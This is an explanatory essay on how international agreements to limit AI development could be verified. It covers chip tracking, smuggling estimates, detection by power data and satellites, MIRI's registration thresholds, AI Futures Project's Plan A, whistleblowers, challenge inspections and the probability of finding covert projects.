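Chip tracking is weakest for chips sold before it began. Companies resell old servers, go bankrupt or throw equipment away without telling the manufacturer, so even an honest country would be unable to locate some of its chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to keep track of chips after inspectors have found them. The low-tech way is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors could start immediately if countries let them in. The high-tech way is to have each chip report its own location.

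One version of the high-tech method uses the speed of light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the computer times the reply:

distance ≤ (reply time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. That is enough to tell a data centre in Malaysia from one in Beijing. An offline chip sends no reply, so trackers know that it is missing but not where it went.

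### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls have been the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It is about 40 times the size of the cluster on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model.

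Two alleged cases account for most of the publicly known total. US prosecutors have charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly shown where the rest went.

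All the alleged cases together come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch adjusts this number for doubtful allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed, roughly like this:

actual total = alleged total × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Suppose half of the alleged chips reached China. The actual total is then 564,000 if investigators detect 25% of all smuggling, 176,000 if they detect 80%, and 1.4 million if they detect 10%. Epoch AI uses roughly this range of detection rates, with 25% in the middle, and says that estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced its choice. The detection rate is hard to measure more accurately because that would require knowing how much smuggling everyone missed.

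Epoch also estimated the total by multiplying the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the cases. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both methods rely partly on the same press reports.

Trade records alone reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, around 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case. The average shipment was worth $268,000, about as much as one server with eight leading chips.

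Enforcement against smuggling was poor even before AI chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) notes that China has long smuggled American technology and that this has rarely led to penalties.

Analysts don't agree on how many chips China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the number in two ways. One adds up every chip that China could have made, bought or smuggled. The other works backwards from the computing that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the first estimate were much larger than the second, some chips would have no known use, which is what a covert project would look like. A much larger second estimate would mean that some chips were missing from the records. But both estimates have margins of error too wide to reveal a project with 1% of the country's chips.

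Smuggled chips are easier to find than a covert project in one way, because selling them is legal within China and dealers advertise and talk to reporters. A government that wanted chips for secret work could take them from its own companies without advertising. But investigators looking for smuggled chips can't enter Chinese data centres, while inspectors under a treaty could visit at least the declared ones.

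### Power and buildings

An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Sixteen of them use about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. A thousand use 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a medium-sized factory. A hundred thousand use 140 megawatts, so they need a large grid connection and rows of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Newer chips do the same work with less power, which is making a given amount of computing harder to spot this way.

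Satellites and power data are best at finding tens of thousands of chips in one place. They are much worse at showing what the chips are for, because a data centre that trains a banned model looks the same from above as one that runs a shopping website.

Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that a huge military command complex could hide a data centre for developing human-level AI. He acknowledges that his "preliminary, non-specialist review" found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a government with such a programme would try to conceal it. But it would do so in any large building in China, so possible concealment is no reason to suspect this one in particular. The case for looking further has to rest on other evidence, such as chip deliveries or unexplained power lines.

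### MIRI's limit of 16 chips

Scher's example is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that relies heavily on tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, power data, informants and inspections.

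Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to register it. The limit is meant to be low enough to prevent dangerous training on unregistered chips, but high enough that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident.

A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s is too slow to train a large model but adequate for a lot of research. At 40% of peak speed, it performs 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It would need 18 days to reach the level at which monitoring begins and about five years to reach the ban. In less than two days, it could perform 10²¹ FLOP, enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

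Someone could try to get around the limit with distributed training, in which many small clusters, called nodes, each work on a different part of the training text and combine their results over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, because it treated chips as one cluster if they worked together, or if the connections between them carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total. But the rule would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one node would see only a small cluster of a permitted size, and its owner could deny any link to the others.

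In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a change to the definition. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes. The change lowers the number of A100s allowed at one site without registration from 50 to 16.

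A node's memory limits the size of the model it can train, because it normally has to hold the whole model during training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, mostly to calculate corrections to the weights. A node with 1,280 gigabytes can therefore hold a model with up to 80 billion weights. To train a larger model, the violator has to split it across several sites, which must then constantly exchange intermediate results over slow connections.

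MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model in this way and requires five times as many nodes. Technicians would need to visit each of the network's tens of thousands of nodes, and MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that this could stay secret. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

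They also describe an attempt to match the world's leading models, but the treaty's ban starts much lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. One node with 16 H100-equivalents would need five years to do that much computation, so ten nodes would need six months if their slow connections caused no delay. If those connections cut their speed by three-quarters, 40 nodes could finish in the same six months. MIRI's argument that somebody would reveal the project is convincing for tens of thousands of sites, but much weaker for 40. The resulting model would be well behind today's leading models, though better methods would make such a model more capable each year.

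### Plan A and the chips that nobody finds

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how much computing a government could hide. It is a fictional history in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and check on each other. The authors recommend the plan but don't predict it, and they put the chance that it happens at 3 to 15% (Hamamoto 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*).

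In the scenario, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first, and within a year inspectors account for every owner of more than about 2,800. They can't trace about 1% of sales, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records and some chips have gone out of use. Satellite images later lead them to data centres with half of the missing chips. To find the rest, both governments offer cash and legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward.

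The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing by the start of the deal (an 80% range). The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It counts only what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American intelligence might well have strong suspicions.

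In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median for the project is 1.5 million, without accounting for the chance that it is discovered later. Even 200,000 is more than ten times the size of the cluster that trained Llama 3, so accounting for nearly all chips can still leave out a very large laboratory.

Epoch's smuggling estimate suggests that the upper end of 1.4% could be too low. Its median is about 3% of the world's stock of chips, and the publicly alleged cases cover less than half of that. But under export controls, investigators can search mostly outside China, while under Plan A they could also compare Chinese owners' declarations with the chip makers' sales. The 1.4% figure probably depends most on the year before the deal, when no inspectors are present and a government that expects an agreement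 has time to prepare.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. This differs slightly from the main scenario, in which each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario, so his post is not an independent check.

### Why the plan tolerates some hidden chips

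Plan A can accept a hidden project because it expects that project to be slow. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing makes rapid AI self-improvement six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with k times less computing would be slower by a factor of:

slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ k)

By this estimate, a hidden project with a hundredth of the computing would take 36 years to make the progress that the legal projects make in one, with a range of about 12 to 64 years. This fits Alexander's summary, in which the hidden chips become dangerous only after more than a decade.

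The hidden project could skip years of work by stealing the weights of a legal model or distilling one. Plan A lists better limits on distillation as a subject for further research, and says its team had different intuitions about covert projects. Plan A would also publish almost all AI research, which would give the hidden project access to new methods. It tries to offset this by steering legal companies towards progress that comes from more chips, since chips are harder to copy.

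MIRI's plan is more sensitive to hidden chips than Plan A. In Plan A, legal projects keep adding chips, reaching 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, so a hidden stock of 1.5 million shrinks to 0.0025% of the total. Under MIRI's halt, legal projects stop advancing, and a project using the same hidden stock could eventually overtake them. This helps explain why MIRI wants to register clusters as small as 17 chips, while Plan A's first-year search only covers clusters down to about 2,800 chips.

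### Searching through people

People can reveal what chip records don't show, such as what a cluster is for. MIRI's draft treaty offers rewards and legal protection to researchers who report secret work. How much that helps depends on how many people know about the work. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of speaking up in a given year, a team of 20 has about a 10% chance of being exposed that year, while exposure of a project with 2,000 staff is practically certain. Real secrets last longer than this calculation suggests, because people who all fear the same punishment tend to stay silent together, and most staff may see only a harmless-looking part of the work, as in the Soviet biological programme. AI agents could also make leaks rarer by replacing most of a project's engineers, which would leave fewer people who could report it.

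Intelligence agencies can recruit someone inside a project, intercept messages or follow money, so they don't have to wait for an insider to come forward. But public evidence suggests they started late on AI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* takes the sudden rise of DeepSeek as evidence that the United States and its partners lack a reliable way to follow Chinese AI development. DeepSeek was publishing papers at the time, so a secret project should be harder to follow. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' help.

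*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make electronic spying cheap but flood analysts with noise and false information, so human sources will matter more. It also forecasts that counterintelligence services will use AI to predict where foreign spies will operate. It is unclear whether spies or counterintelligence services will gain more from AI.

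Inspectors can also interview researchers, including people who have recently left the field or moved to an unexplained government job. An interview works best when the inspector already has a document to compare with the answers. Plan A lists reliable AI lie detectors, which would make interviews far more powerful, among its top priorities for faster development. It also warns of the harm that a government could do with one.

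A challenge inspection is a visit, requested by one country, to a site that another country has not declared. MIRI's treaty would let the United States and China choose sites at random or on suspicion. Random visits alone would find little. If ten hidden sites were among 100,000 possible buildings, 500 random visits would have only a 5% chance of finding one. With a good lead, a single visit may be enough, and evidence from one site could expose the rest of a distributed network.

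Investigating a suspected undeclared project is politically difficult because someone has to make the accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but in its first 25 years no country asked for one. A government that asks for an inspection and finds nothing looks foolish, and may face the same demand in return.

The table gives rough judgements of how large a project has to be before each search is likely to notice it:

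| Search | Project it could notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | A buyer of thousands of chips | Old stock, smugglers and false customers |
| Location replies from chips | Any missing chip in the system | Cannot say where a silent chip is |
| Power data and satellites | Tens of thousands of chips at one site | Lawful data centres look the same |
| Whistleblowers | Hundreds of staff or more | Fear, and staff who know only their own part |
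| Intelligence agencies | Any size, given a reason to look | Noise and planted information |
| Interviews | Any size, if someone who knows is in the room | Rehearsed or frightened answers |
| Challenge inspections | Even one server, at the right address | Need a lead and a willing accuser |

A research group with 8 or 16 chips escapes every search that depends on size. It uses little power, needs few staff and may have bought its server legally years ago. Someone might report it, but that isn't reliable. A ban on small-scale research would therefore have to rely mainly on people obeying it, and on detecting the results later if someone tries to use them in a large training run.

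### How several weak searches combine

None of these searches is very reliable alone, so planners hope that several together will be. As an illustration with invented odds, suppose chip records have a 10% chance of exposing a particular project in any year, satellites and power data 15%, and human sources 20%. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within three years is:

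P = 1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80)³ ≈ 77%

In practice the same precautions can defeat all three. A military project that uses old chips on a guarded base, with staff who can't travel, is hard for every method at once. Suppose 30% of covert projects are like this and no search ever finds them. To keep the average odds unchanged, the yearly chances for the other 70% have to be higher, at about 14%, 21% and 29%. The chance of finding a project within three years is then:

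P = 0.70 × [1 − (0.857 × 0.786 × 0.714)³] ≈ 62%

The gap grows with time. After ten years, the independent searches would have found the project with more than 99% probability, but with the shared blind spot the probability can never exceed 70%. Repeating the same searches doesn't help find a project that they all miss, but a different kind of search might, even if its chance of success is low.

Governments can't observe how many projects they all miss, but they can have a team try to hide a harmless computing cluster in their own country and see whether the usual methods find it. Such exercises would also show how often searchers accuse innocent sites.

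### What an alarm is worth

A second illustration concerns false alarms. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival has a covert project. Its searches would raise an alarm 60% of the time if the project existed, and 5% of the time if it did not. After an alarm, the chance of a real project is:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 57%

If the searches find nothing, the chance falls to:

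(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

An alarm from a fairly good system is thus right only about half the time. That easily justifies a challenge inspection but falls far short of justifying an air strike. A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the chance that the project is real to 94%, if it came from independent evidence. One lesson of Iraq is that a second agency repeating the same informant's story adds nothing.

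The starting estimate matters just as much. If the government had started at 1%, the first alarm would have raised its estimate to only about 11%. A state that deeply distrusts its rival and one that mostly trusts it can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same satellite image without either reasoning badly.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that governments can watch AI closely enough for such plans to work. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that observability was a problem for a proposal under which states would threaten sabotage to deter one another from racing to superintelligence. Each state would need to know how close its rivals were to superintelligence, because it would act too late if it missed a breakthrough and might attack needlessly if it wrongly believed one had occurred.

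In June 2026, Anthropic drew a similar contrast between data centres and missile silos. A silo is a large, fixed structure with one purpose, so finding one by satellite tells investigators most of what they need to know. After finding a data centre, they would still have to work out what it is being used for.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, applies this to the plan's system of deterrence, in which each country could destroy the other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and both sides know it. For AI, the essay argues, the warning would be closer to a verdict from a panel of experts known for disagreeing. It also criticises the plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before either side destroys the other's data centres. One of the plan's authors, replying for the team, invited better ideas and said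 that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than the present situation.

Another objection in the essay is that a system for finding secret projects could become one for watching everybody, because Plan A would give governments physical access to much of what passes through AI systems. The author replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, and that the plan would still work with more privacy. Neither side can show whether a real government would protect that privacy or use the system to watch everybody.

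The AI Futures Project argues that cheating would not be worth it, because a covert project has less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. A reader of its blog objected that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. China could sign, keep a small project going and benefit from the American slowdown even if the project achieved nothing. This seems right, but discovery would end the slowdown and might bring sanctions or worse.

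The hardest objection to answer is that chips may stop being the bottleneck. In comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic predicted that researchers would discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted limits on sharing research instead of openness. The authors replied that Plan A does try to slow progress in methods. Another commenter thought about 90% of this progress depends on large-scale computing, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for past improvements.

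Alexander supports the plan but accepts that it will work only for a limited time. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, he writes, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He thinks that point is probably decades away if governments take some cheap steps to delay it. At the faster rates of algorithmic progress measured in recent years, it could come much sooner.
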